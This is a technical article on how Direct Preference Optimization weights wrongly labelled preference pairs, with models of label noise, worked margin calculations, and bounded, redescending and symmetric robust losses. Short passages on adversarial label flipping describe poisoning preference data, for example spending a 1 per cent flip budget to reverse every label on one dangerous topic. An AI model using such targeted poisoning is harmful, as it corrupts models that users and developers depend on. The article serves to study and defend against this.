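# How DPO weights mislabelled preference pairs, and what bounded-gradient losses gain and cost

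## Preference pairs, wrong labels and the DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model on the comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward. DPO replaces both stages with one classification loss on a fixed dataset. The labels in that dataset are DPO's only evidence of what people prefer, and some of them are wrong. How much harm a wrong label does depends on the shape of the loss. DPO's loss gives a pair more weight the more strongly the model's own ranking contradicts the label, and researchers have since proposed many losses that limit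 this weight.

### From comparisons to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks one response as better. That response is the labelled winner and the other is the labelled loser, even if the label is wrong. Labels can come from crowd workers, a trained reward model or a language model acting as judge. Two datasets recur in this literature. TL;DR pairs each Reddit post with two candidate summaries, and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (Anthropic HH) consist of about 170,000 conversations that each end in two alternative replies.

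The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, gives such labels a probabilistic meaning. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

p = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. Adding the same number to both rewards leaves p unchanged, because p depends only on the gap.

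RLHF starts from a reference model π_ref, usually the language model as it stands after supervised fine-tuning on good examples. It then looks for a model π that earns a high average reward without moving far from the reference:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution over responses is from the reference's, and β sets how heavily the objective penalises that distance. A large β keeps the model close to the reference. As β shrinks towards zero, the best model puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. Values of 0.1 and 0.5 are common in DPO experiments. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, found 0.1 best for dialogue and 0.5 best for summaries.

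This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes the probabilities add up to one and which nobody can compute for a language model. Rafailov and colleagues take logarithms and solve for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

They then put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels, and the preference probability depends only on two log ratios that are easy to compute. The quantity β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] is the implicit reward of a response. The implicit reward of the labelled winner minus that of the labelled loser is the labelled margin z, and σ(z) is the probability that the model assigns to the label. Maximum likelihood now gives the DPO loss, averaged over the dataset:

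ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)).

This is the logistic loss of binary classification, with the language model as the classifier. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that an implicit reward can match any Bradley-Terry reward function up to a term that depends only on the prompt. That term changes neither the preferences nor the best model, so using the language model as the classifier loses no generality. But the argument assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and a flipped label violates that assumption.

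### One pair, labelled both ways

Suppose a Reddit post about a loan between two brothers has two summaries, an accurate one (A) and one that reverses who owes the money (B). The reference model gives A a log-probability of −60 and B one of −55. After some training, the policy gives them −52 and −67. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 for A and 0.1 × (−12) = −1.2 for B.

The true margin m is the implicit reward of the response that is actually better minus that of the other, whatever the label. Here m = 0.8 − (−1.2) = 2. If the annotator marked A as better, then z = m = 2, the model gives the label a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the annotator marked the other response by mistake, then z = −m = −2, the probability falls to 0.12, and the loss rises to 2.13. For any pair, flipping the correct label adds m to the loss, since log(1 + e^m) − log(1 + e^(−m)) =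 m.

When training begins, the model and its reference are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has the same loss, log 2 (about 0.69). Correctly and incorrectly labelled pairs begin to differ in loss only as the model learns to rank responses.

Even then they come apart imperfectly, because a model can also be mistaken about a pair with a correct label. Suppose that the model prefers summary B, perhaps because it is more fluent, and that m = −2. The possible cases are these:

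| | Model ranks the better response higher (m = 2) | Model ranks it lower (m = −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | z = 2, loss 0.13 | z = −2, loss 2.13 |
| Label wrong | z = −2, loss 2.13 | z = 2, loss 0.13 |

A hard pair is one that is correctly labelled but that the model ranks wrongly, and the model has the most to learn from such pairs. A hard pair has the same labelled margin, z, as a wrongly labelled pair that the model ranks correctly. Whoever trains the model can compute z but not m, so a loss that depends only on z has to treat the two alike, which is the source of much of the dispute over robust losses.

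### Ambiguous pairs

Competent annotators disagree on some pairs because the responses are about equally good or because people value different things in them, so neither label is wrong. In Bradley-Terry terms, p is close to one half, and a label for the less popular response is a legitimate draw from the distribution. If 70 per cent of annotators choose A, a dataset in which 30 per cent of the labels favour B is accurate, and maximum likelihood recovers the correct reward gap of log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. Discarding the minority labels would make the model overconfident.

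Rafailov and colleagues provide a glimpse of how common such splits are. In their human evaluation of summaries, two people agreed 65 per cent of the time when comparing DPO's output with that of a well-tuned RLHF model. They agreed 87 per cent of the time when one of the two summaries came from the same RLHF model at a sampling setting that made it much worse. A short calculation turns agreement into a rate of minority labels. If each rater independently picks the more popular summary with probability q, two raters agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 65 per cent then implies q ≈ 0.77, and agreement of 87 per cent implies q ≈ 0.93. On closely matched summaries, some 23 per cent of single labels would go against the majority without anyone having slipped. (The calculation assumes that all pairs in a comparison split raters equally, which is surely too simple.)

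Papers on noisy preferences often group wrong labels with ambiguous preferences. Liang and colleagues count "incorrect or ambiguous preferences" as noise, and Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use nearly the same words. But the formal models in both papers describe flipped labels, not ambiguity.

### Four models of label error

The simplest model is the random flip: with probability η, the flip rate, winner and loser change places regardless of what the pair contains. If annotators truly prefer y₁ with probability p, the recorded labels favour it with probability

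(1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = p + η(1 − 2p).

Flips therefore pull every preference towards one half. At η = 0.2, a preference of 0.9 becomes 0.74, while a preference of 0.5 is unchanged. In ordinary classification, errors can also be more common in one class than the other. Liang and colleagues point out that this complication does not arise for pairs, because the order of two responses is arbitrary and swapping them swaps the classes. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the flip rate is known, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation. The noise parameter ε is the flip rate that a user supplies to a loss, and it may differ from η.

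Huber corruption (Huber, 1964) is more permissive. The data come from a mixture (1 − η)P + ηQ, where P is the clean distribution and Q can be any distribution, including one whose errors cluster on one topic. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) adapt this to preferences in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*. Their Q changes only the labels, not the prompts or responses, and η stays below one half. They also assume that a model fitted to clean data would give flipped labels almost no probability. This is plausible for the two summaries of the loan but fails for ambiguous pairs, where either label has a probability near one half.

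A third approach gives each pair its own probability of being flipped. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, see no grounds for assuming that annotators err at the same rate on every kind of content. They predict the flip probability by logistic regression from the length of the responses, their perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is under the model) and the size of the implicit reward margin. They reason that long or convoluted responses are harder to judge.

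In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) simulate two annotators whose errors depend on the pair. Both use rewards from a "gold" reward model, which the paper treats as the truth. The stochastic annotator prefers y₁ with probability σ((r₁ − r₂)/T), where r₁ and r₂ are the gold rewards and T is a temperature that makes the choice more random as it rises. The Gaussian annotator adds independent normal noise with standard deviation δ to each reward and picks the response with the higher total. Its chance of a wrong label is Φ(−|r₁ − r₂|/(√2·δ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under both rules, errors are most common when the two rewards are nearly equal and rare when the gap is large.

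The worst case is an adversary that sees the dataset, and perhaps the loss, and can flip any labels it chooses up to a fixed budget, say ηn out of n pairs. If one dangerous topic makes up 1 per cent of the data, a budget of 1 per cent is enough to reverse every label on that topic, whereas random flips at the same rate would reverse only about 1 per cent of them. A guarantee against random flips therefore doesn't protect against this adversary. Xu and colleagues mention malicious alteration of labels as a source of noise, but they still model the noise as probabilistic.

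### How common are wrong labels?

Liang and colleagues write that many recent studies have observed noise of 20 to 40 per cent, and they cite seven works. One is a paper by Gao and colleagues, whose abstract gives the same range. The other six match, by author and year, the references in a table in that paper. The seven citations are therefore one compilation and the studies it lists.

The table reports rates of disagreement with a reference label. Only one row covers human annotators, at 19 to 37 per cent on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. Gao and colleagues take that figure from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. The other rows cover AI judges, at 15 to about 41 per cent, and reward models, at 21 to 37 per cent. The rates for AI judges and reward models matter to anyone who trains on machine-made labels, but they are poor evidence about human labels, because they measure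 how often a machine disagrees with labels that may themselves be mistaken or contested.

The settings that Gao and colleagues used for their simulations show how poorly such a figure can measure error. They searched for the temperature at which the stochastic annotator reaches each noise rate. On TL;DR, a temperature of 0.9 gave 20 per cent and 1.25 gave 25 per cent; on the helpfulness part of Anthropic HH, 0.75 gave 25 per cent and 1.06 gave 30 per cent. At a temperature of 1, the annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and interpolating between their values gives noise rates of about 21 per cent on TL;DR and 29 per cent on HH. If the gold rewards are on the Bradley-Terry scale, which is an open question, annotators who behaved exactly as DPO assumes would fall within the 20 to 40 per cent range without making any mistakes.

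The other figure in circulation is for Anthropic HH. Fujisawa and colleagues write that over 25 per cent of the dataset's feedback is reportedly inconsistent, citing a 2025 audit of the dataset by Chehbouni and colleagues, a 2024 paper on robust DPO by Wu and colleagues, and *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* by Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024). The last of these presents a training method and does not list an audit of labels among its contributions. It gives both labelling errors and the inherent ambiguity of preference data as reasons why reward models go wrong. The term "inconsistent" can also describe disagreement as well as error.

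Fujisawa and colleagues also estimate for themselves that about 25 per cent of the labels in Anthropic HH are bad. They trained a small language model on the dataset with their own loss, Hölder-DPO, and calculated the share from the probabilities that the trained model gave to the labels, without relabelling any data. In a test on film reviews with 40 per cent of labels deliberately flipped, the same estimator returned 24 per cent at its default setting and 44 per cent at another, though it came close to the true rate on a cleaned-up version of the dialogues. When the researchers inspected pairs that the method had flagged in the original dataset, they often found that both responses gave information in answer to a harmful request. A model ought to refuse such a request, so neither response is good, and the label is closer to arbitrary than to wrong.

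Both figures are best read as rates of disagreement. Even when every pair has a clear answer, disagreement overstates error if the reference is also fallible. Two raters who err independently at rate e disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so disagreement of 20 to 40 per cent corresponds to error rates of 11 to 28 per cent. Ambiguous pairs lower this estimate further, while mistakes that both raters share raise it because they don't produce disagreement. The true flip rate in a typical human dataset is probably well below 40 per cent, but it cannot be determined precisely from these sources. It is also unlikely to be zero, which affects how to interpret experiments that add artificial flips. If 15 per cent of labels are already wrong, flipping a random 20 per cent brings the total to 0.15 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.3) = 29 per cent, and the condition that experimenters report as noise-free has a flip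 rate of 15 per cent.

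## How a wrong label comes to carry more weight

Flipping a pair's label adds m to its loss. But gradient descent uses the slope of the loss, not its value, so how much the flipped pair affects training depends on how steep the loss is at its margin.

### The DPO gradient weight

Differentiating ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)) gives

ℓ′(z) = −e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z)) = −σ(−z).

The gradient weight w(z) is minus this slope, and it measures how hard a pair pushes its own labelled margin up. For DPO, then,

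w(z) = σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z),

which is the probability that the model gives to the opposite label. By the chain rule, the pair's gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

−β · w(z) · [∇log π(labelled winner) − ∇log π(labelled loser)].

The bracket sets the direction of the update, which makes the labelled winner more probable relative to the labelled loser, and w(z) sets the update's strength. Rafailov and colleagues annotate this factor "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong", and they report that the model can degenerate without it. Their description holds only if the label is correct, because on a mislabelled pair the weight is highest when the model's reward estimate is right.

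DPO gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1. All margins start at zero, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, and that weight can never double, however far the pair's margin moves against its label. The weight rises with the loss (w = 1 − e^(−ℓ)), so ranking pairs by loss or by weight gives the same order.

### The same pair, right and wrong

Take a pair with true margin m. With the correct label, z = m and the weight is σ(−m). With the flipped label, z = −m and the weight is σ(m). The weight ratio is therefore

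w(−m)/w(m) = σ(m)/σ(−m) = e^m.

For the two summaries of the loan, where m = 2, the wrong label has a weight of 0.88 and the right one 0.12, a ratio of 7.4. The ratio is 2.7 at m = 1 and about 55 at m = 4.

When m is negative, the ratio drops below one. If the model prefers the fluent but false summary and m = −2, the wrong label matches the model's preference and has a weight of only 0.12, while the correct label would have 0.88. So a wrong label gets more weight than a correct one only on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. If the model has learned nothing, m is zero and both labels have the same weight.

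### The share of flipped pairs in the total

To see what the ratio does to a whole dataset, suppose that a fraction η of the labels are flips and that every pair has the same true margin m. The flipped pairs' share of the total weight is then

ησ(m) / [ησ(m) + (1 − η)σ(−m)] = ηe^m / (ηe^m + 1 − η).

The table shows this for η = 0.2. Correct pairs push the true margin m up and flipped pairs push it down, so the average net push, given in the last column, is (1 − η)σ(−m) − ησ(m).

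| True margin m | Weight of a correct pair | Weight of a flipped pair | Flipped pairs' share of total weight | Net push on m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20% | +0.30 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 40% | +0.07 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 65% | −0.08 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 93% | −0.18 |

Each extra unit of margin multiplies the odds of the flipped share by e, whatever the flip rate, so the share grows even in a fairly clean dataset. With 5 per cent of labels wrong, it would be 28 per cent at m = 2 and 74 per cent at m = 4. But the total weight shrinks as the margin grows. At η = 0.2, the average weight per pair falls from 0.50 at m = 0 to 0.21 at m = 4, so the flipped pairs' 93 per cent share at m = 4 is of a total less than half its original size.

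### Where the pushes cancel

The two sides balance when (1 − η)σ(−m) = ησ(m), that is, when e^m = (1 − η)/η. The cancelling margin is

m = log((1 − η)/η),

which is 1.39 for a flip rate of 20 per cent, 2.94 for 5 per cent and 0.41 for 40 per cent. Below this margin the average update raises m, and above it the average update lowers m. At the balance point, flipped pairs hold exactly half of the total weight, whatever the flip rate.

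This limits how literally the lower rows of the table can be read. If all pairs moved together, their common margin would settle at 1.39 and would reach 2 or 4 only by overshooting. Those rows apply to pairs whose margins other pairs have raised, such as the few mislabelled pairs on a topic where annotators are otherwise reliable. Margins vary within a real dataset, and the share varies with them.

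Liang and colleagues reach the same point by asking which model minimises the expected DPO loss under random flips. If P* is the true probability that annotators prefer y₁, their Theorem 3.2 shows that the optimal model reproduces the rate at which the randomly flipped labels favour y₁,

P* + (1 − 2P*)η.

This is because the logistic loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the recorded frequency. For a pair on which all competent annotators agree, P* = 1 and the optimal probability is 1 − η. Setting σ(m) = 1 − η again gives m = log((1 − η)/η). A flip rate of 20 per cent therefore reduces the best margin for such a pair from infinity, its value with clean labels, to 1.39.

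Subtracting one half from the theorem's optimal probability gives (1 − 2η)(P* − ½), which has the same sign as P* − ½ as long as η is below one half. With enough data and a flexible enough model, DPO trained on randomly flipped labels would therefore still rank every pair correctly by implicit reward, but with less confidence. Liang and colleagues conclude that DPO is "not noise-tolerant", meaning that the optimum moves.

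A loss of confidence can still change what the model writes, because the implicit reward measures change from the reference model, which may give the worse response a higher probability. In the loan example, the reference gives the false summary B about 148 times the probability of the accurate summary A. Suppose that 95 per cent of annotators prefer A and that β = 0.5. With clean labels, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of A over B by (0.95/0.05)^(1/β) = 361, making A 2.4 times as probable as B. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, A is labelled the better summary only 77 per cent of the time, and the factor falls to (0.77/0.23)² ≈ 11. B then remains 13 times as probable as A, although A still has the higher implicit reward. A smaller β makes this outcome less likely, since at β = 0.1 the factor with flipped labels would be about 180,000.

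### How the effect develops during training

At the first step, DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5, so wrong labels count no more than correct ones. They still weaken the training signal, because each flipped label cancels the push of a correct one. When a fraction η = 0.2 of labels are flipped, the net push is 0.30 instead of 0.50, which is 60 per cent of its clean strength and in the same direction. This remains roughly true while margins are small. At a margin of m = 0.1, a mislabelled pair gets only 1.11 times the weight of a correctly labelled one.

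Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse this early phase. They follow gradient descent for a limited number of steps, while the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value. In their model, examples form two clusters in the language model's internal representation. One response is better throughout one cluster, and the other response is better throughout the other. Under conditions on the separation of the clusters, the share of new pairs that the trained model ranks wrongly is at most

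c · exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))),

where d is the dimension of the representation, γ measures how tightly each cluster gathers around its centre, and c is a constant. The flip rate does not appear in the bound. It only determines where the bound holds: the rate must stay below one half by a distance that shrinks like √(log N/N) as the number of pairs N grows. At a flip rate of exactly one half, the expected error is one half too. On this account, a model in the first phase of training can tolerate a great many random flips, because the correct labels outvote them. The bound covers several losses besides DPO. While margins are close to zero, the loss enters mainly through its slope there, which acts much like a learning rate.

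Voting of this kind only works if pairs share parameters. The simplest setting in which to see this is a log-linear policy, in which log π(y|x) equals θ·ψ(x, y) up to a normalising term, ψ being a fixed vector of features and θ the parameters. Chowdhury and colleagues note that a language model takes this form if one treats everything below the last layer as fixed. Write v for the features of the labelled winner minus those of the labelled loser. One gradient step of size λ on pair j then changes the labelled margin of pair i by

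λβ² · w(z_j) · (v_i · v_j).

If the two feature differences are orthogonal, training on one pair has no effect on the other. If this held for all pairs, the model would learn each pair only from its own label. A flipped pair's labelled margin would rise from zero just as a correct pair's does, its weight would fall from 0.5 along the same path, and flipped pairs' share of the total weight would stay at η. Wrong labels gain weight because the model learns the right answer from other pairs and then contradicts the wrong labels.

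Im and Li assume that the representations within each cluster have a great deal in common. To support this, they measured how Meta's Llama-3.1-8B represents statements that express particular personality traits or views. Each statement's representation had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the centre of its cluster, where 1 means an identical direction. This shows that the clusters are tight, but not that the two clusters are far apart. Short statements on a single theme also fit the assumption more easily than pairs of long responses on mixed topics.

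The model first learns features that many pairs share. Suppose that 1,000 pairs share a feature and 200 of them have wrong labels. In an early pass through the data, the feature gets 800 pushes in the right direction and 200 in the wrong one, a net 600, while a feature unique to one pair gets a single push. If both kinds of feature are about equally large, the model learns the general pattern hundreds of times faster than any individual exception. True margins therefore rise even on flipped pairs, and the weight of the wrong labels climbs from 0.5 towards 0.8.

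Even after the pushes on the shared feature nearly cancel, the model keeps learning the features peculiar to each pair. At the cancelling margin for η = 0.2, a flipped pair pushes on its own peculiar features with a weight of 0.8 and a correct pair with a weight of 0.2, so the model memorises each wrong label four times as fast as each right one. As it does, the flipped pairs' labelled margins rise from −1.39 through zero, their weights fall to 0.5 and below, and the inflation fades. These pairs stop holding back the shared features, but the model has now learned the wrong answer for them and for any text that resembles them. A low weight late in training can therefore mean that the model has already memorised a wrong label.

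Results from Liang and colleagues suggest that real training follows this course only in part. They trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on TL;DR after artificially flipping some labels, then examined the fifth of pairs with the highest loss, and therefore the highest weight. About 34 per cent of these pairs had flipped labels, compared with 100 per cent in the table's idealised dataset, which has 20 per cent flips and equal margins. A random fifth would contain flips at the dataset's overall rate, which was 20 or 40 per cent in their noisy conditions, so flipped pairs were at most modestly concentrated among those with the highest weight. The rest of the highest-weight pairs were hard or ambiguous ones, plus any whose labels were already wrong in TL;DR.

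Ambiguity alone can account for much of this overlap. Suppose that 60 per cent of annotators prefer one response and the flip rate is 30 per cent. The optimal model then gives the majority label a probability of 0.54, so a pair with that label has a weight of 0.46 and its flipped copy has a weight of 0.54. The ratio between the two weights is e^m, which is large only when m is large, and m is never large on contested pairs. Liang and colleagues prove that flipped pairs are certain to have the higher loss only if the model predicts such preferences to within 4 percentage points of the optimum.

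They also report that the losses of flipped and clean pairs move closer together between the first epoch (a full pass through the data) and the second, as expected if the model is memorising. But they computed the second epoch's losses using the model from the end of the first epoch as the reference. This resets every margin to zero at the start of the second epoch, so some of the narrowing may come from how they measured the losses.

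Their win rates by epoch are better evidence. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of 500 posts with the dataset's preferred summaries. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, Mistral-7B trained by DPO won 56.8 per cent of comparisons after one epoch and 48.6 per cent after three. Llama-2-7B fell from 42.4 to 39.2 per cent, which could be chance, since the sampling error on each rate is about 2 points. Without added flips, Llama-2-7B improved from 49.0 to 53.6 per cent between its first and second epochs. Longer training therefore seems to help without added flips but hurt with them. This fits the account above but does not establish that the gradient weight is responsible.

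### A flip shifts the gradient by a constant

The strongest objection to describing DPO as a loss that amplifies noise follows from the same formula. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, compare a flipped pair with the correct pair that it displaced. Let v now point from the worse response's features to the better one's. The correct pair has the gradient −βσ(−m)v and the flipped pair has +βσ(m)v. The difference is

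βσ(m)v + βσ(−m)v = βv,

because σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1. The margin has dropped out. In a log-linear policy, a flip changes the pair's gradient by the same vector at the first step as at the last, whether the model is ignorant, confident or mistaken.

The same result follows from the earlier calculation that a flip adds m to the loss, because the slope of m with respect to itself is 1. Training on noisy labels is equivalent to training on clean ones with an extra term in the loss, the sum of m over the flipped pairs. This term penalizes the true margin at a fixed rate, so the net push in the table simplifies to σ(−m) − η, which is the push from clean data minus a constant.

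At m = 0, flipping a label removes a correct push of 0.50 and adds a wrong push of 0.50. At m = 4, it removes 0.02 and adds 0.98. The total is 1 in both cases, but the wrong push accounts for half of the harm early in training and nearly all of it later. The flipped pair's weight measures only the wrong push, so its growth doesn't show that the loss from the missing correct push is shrinking.

The length of βv does vary, depending on how different the two responses are in the model's features. Yang and colleagues can therefore compute it before training starts, and they use it to choose which pairs to trim. In their experiment with 160,000 pairs of Reddit comments, the text encoder gave both comments the same features in 35,256 pairs, so βv had a length of zero for those pairs and flipping their labels would change nothing.

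Yang and colleagues show that, for any differentiable policy, the difference between the two gradients equals the gradient of the true margin and does not depend on the weight. In the log-linear case this shift is one fixed vector, but in a neural network it changes as the parameters change. The two weights always add up to 1 in both cases.

A constant push can still move the model by different amounts, depending on how firmly the clean data hold the margin in place. That depends on the curvature of the loss, σ(m)σ(−m), which falls from 0.25 at m = 0 to 0.10 at m = 2 and 0.02 at m = 4. Yang and colleagues give the extreme example of a completely flat loss, on which a constant wrong push moves the parameters by the same distance at every step and never stops. Their guarantees therefore assume that training stays within a bounded region around the reference model, where the curvature cannot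 vanish.

In DPO the drift does stop at the cancelling margin, but because the loss is flat at large margins, the first few wrong labels lower that margin the most. On a pair where everyone agrees, raising the flip rate from 1 to 2 per cent lowers the cancelling margin from 4.60 to 3.89. Raising it from 20 to 21 per cent lowers the margin by only 0.06.

### What is left of the claim that DPO amplifies noise

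Liang and colleagues write that DPO's weighting "may amplify the impact of noise", because the weight grows as the model contradicts the label. The weight of a flipped pair does grow, but by less than a factor of two over all of training. The ratio of its weight to that of a correct pair, e^m, has no such limit, and it grows mainly because DPO gives correct pairs less weight as the model learns them. Between m = 0 and m = 4, the weight of a flipped pair roughly doubles, while that of a correct pair falls by a factor of 28.

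That relative effect still caps the margin at log((1 − η)/η) and makes a model with spare capacity memorise wrong labels faster than right ones. Developers usually train language models with optimisers such as Adam, which divide each update by a running measure of recent gradient size. If gradients shrink as the model learns, the divisor shrinks too, so a gradient of constant size from a mislabelled pair moves the parameters further. Yang and colleagues' analysis assumes plain gradient descent and does not cover this case.

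If a loss ignores the margin and gives every pair a fixed weight of 0.5, flipped pairs keep a constant share η of the total weight, but each flip shifts the gradient by exactly as much as in DPO. For any loss on the margin, this shift is w(m) + w(−m), the weight of the correct pair that the dataset lost plus the weight of the flipped pair that it gained. In DPO, this sum is always 1. On pairs that the model ranks confidently and correctly, DPO's w(m) is already close to zero, so a loss has to lower w(−m) to bring the sum below 1. That also reduces the weight of hard pairs with correct labels, because their margins are negative too.

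## Bounded, redescending, symmetric and proper losses

Proposals to make DPO more robust usually change the weight function w(z) and justify the change by one of four properties, which come from robust statistics and research on classification with noisy labels. The properties are easy to confuse, and two of them are mutually exclusive.

### Four definitions

A loss is bounded if its value stays below a fixed limit at every margin, and its weight is bounded if w(z) does. DPO's weight never exceeds 1, but its loss grows without limit, roughly in proportion to |z| once the model strongly contradicts a label. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, use this difference to argue for replacing the log-loss with the squared error of the predicted probability, (1 − σ(z))², known as the Brier score. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, which limits how much one mislabelled pair can add to the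 total loss.

A loss is redescending if its weight falls back to zero as z goes to minus infinity, where the model contradicts the label ever more strongly. DPO's weight approaches 1 in that limit. If a loss is bounded and its weight has a limit as z goes to minus infinity, the loss must be redescending, because a positive limit would make it grow without bound. A redescending loss can still be unbounded. For example, if the weight falls like 1/|z|, the loss grows like log |z|. Papers that recommend a "bounded gradient" as a remedy for DPO often mean a redescending weight, since DPO's weight is already bounded.

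A loss is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is the same for every z. Differentiating this condition gives w(z) = w(−z), so a symmetric loss gives a pair the same weight whichever way the annotator labelled it.

A loss is proper if its average over the labels is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one, and strictly proper if every other prediction gives a higher average. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (Olmin and Lindsten, 2021) applies this standard definition to noisy data. Whether a loss on margins is proper depends on the link, the rule that turns a margin into a probability. DPO uses the link p = σ(z), from the Bradley-Terry model.

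| Loss | Weight w(z) | Bounded loss | Bounded weight | Redescending | Symmetric | Proper with p = σ(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO), log(1 + e^(−z)) | σ(−z) | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Squared, on the margin, (1 − z)² | 2(1 − z) | no | no | no | no | no |
| Squared, on the probability (Brier), σ(−z)² | 2σ(z)σ(−z)² | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Sigmoid, σ(−z) | σ(z)σ(−z) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
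| Unhinged, 1 − z | 1 | no | yes | no | yes | no |

The squared loss on the margin is proper with a different link, p = (1 + z)/2, so *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the losses that can recover probabilities.

Bounding the weight does not bound the gradient that updates the model, because the weight multiplies the difference ∇log π(labelled winner) − ∇log π(labelled loser), whose length has no fixed limit. That length depends on every token of both responses and on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. Fujisawa and colleagues assume in their proofs that ∇log π is never longer than some constant C, so the difference is never longer than 2C. Without such an assumption, a pair with a tiny weight could move the model further than a pair with a large weight.

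### What random flips do to any loss

Take a pair with true margin m and a flip rate of η. A correct label pushes m up with weight w(m) and a flipped one pushes it down with weight w(−m), so the average push is

(1 − η)w(m) − ηw(−m).

Any weight function splits into an even part, which has the same value at m and −m, and an odd part, which changes sign:

e(m) = [w(m) + w(−m)]/2 and o(m) = [w(m) − w(−m)]/2.

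Substituting w(m) = e(m) + o(m) and w(−m) = e(m) − o(m) gives

average push = (1 − 2η)e(m) + o(m).

Flips therefore shrink the even part and leave the odd part unchanged. A single flip shifts the gradient by w(m) + w(−m), and the even part is half of that sum. At η = ½, where the labels are random, the even part vanishes and only the odd part remains.

For DPO, e(m) = ½ and o(m) = σ(−m) − ½, so (1 − 2η)e(m) + o(m) = σ(−m) − η. The odd part is zero at m = 0 and approaches −½ at large margins, so it pulls the margin back towards zero. On a pair where everyone agrees, the push from clean labels is always stronger than this pull. Flips weaken the push but not the pull, so the two cancel at a finite margin.

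The losses themselves split in the same way. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, prove that every classification loss is the sum of a symmetric loss and a term that ignores the label, and that only one such split exists, apart from constants. For DPO it is

log(1 + e^(−z)) = −z/2 + log(2 cosh(z/2)).

The first term is the unhinged loss, up to scale and a constant. The second has the same value at z and −z and penalises large margins of either sign. Near z = 0 the second term is almost flat, so DPO's loss is nearly symmetric there. This explains why random flips at first do little more than slow training.

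Disagreement between annotators changes the same factor in the formula as flipped labels do. If a fraction P* of competent annotators prefer the better response, the factor in front of e(m) becomes (1 − 2η)(2P* − 1). An accurately labelled pair on which 80 per cent of annotators agree therefore produces the same average push as a unanimous pair with 20 per cent of its labels flipped. A loss that depends only on the margin cannot preserve the effect of real disagreement while removing the effect of flips.

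### Symmetric losses in classification

The gradient of a symmetric loss has no odd part, so the average push is (1 − 2η)e(m). Flipped labels slow learning to 60 per cent of its speed on clean data at η = 0.2 and to 20 per cent at η = 0.4, but they don't reverse it as long as η is below 0.5.

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, prove the corresponding result for the whole training objective. Let K be the constant value of ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z). A pair's loss is ℓ(m) with probability 1 − η and K − ℓ(m) with probability η. Averaging over the data gives

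noisy loss = (1 − 2η) · clean loss + ηK.

The noisy objective is the clean one scaled down and shifted by a constant, so the same model minimises both. This holds for any η below one half and any model class, however limited.

The words "however limited" matter, as *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) explains. It builds on Long and Servedio (2010), who constructed data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. If any fraction of the labels is flipped at random, minimising the logistic loss, or any other convex loss of the same general kind, gives a linear classifier no better than guessing. DPO with a log-linear policy is a learner of this type. But van Rooyen and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the model is flexible enough to represent any scoring function. A large language model is very flexible, but a short fine-tuning run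 may use only part of that flexibility, so it is unclear which result better describes DPO in practice.

The unhinged loss is the only convex symmetric loss, up to scale and a constant. Symmetry means that ℓ(z) = K − ℓ(−z). If ℓ is convex, the right-hand side is concave, so ℓ is both convex and concave and must be a straight line. But the unhinged loss has no minimum, because a larger margin always lowers it. Van Rooyen and colleagues therefore confine scores to a range from −B to B, and the best score is then always at one end of the range.

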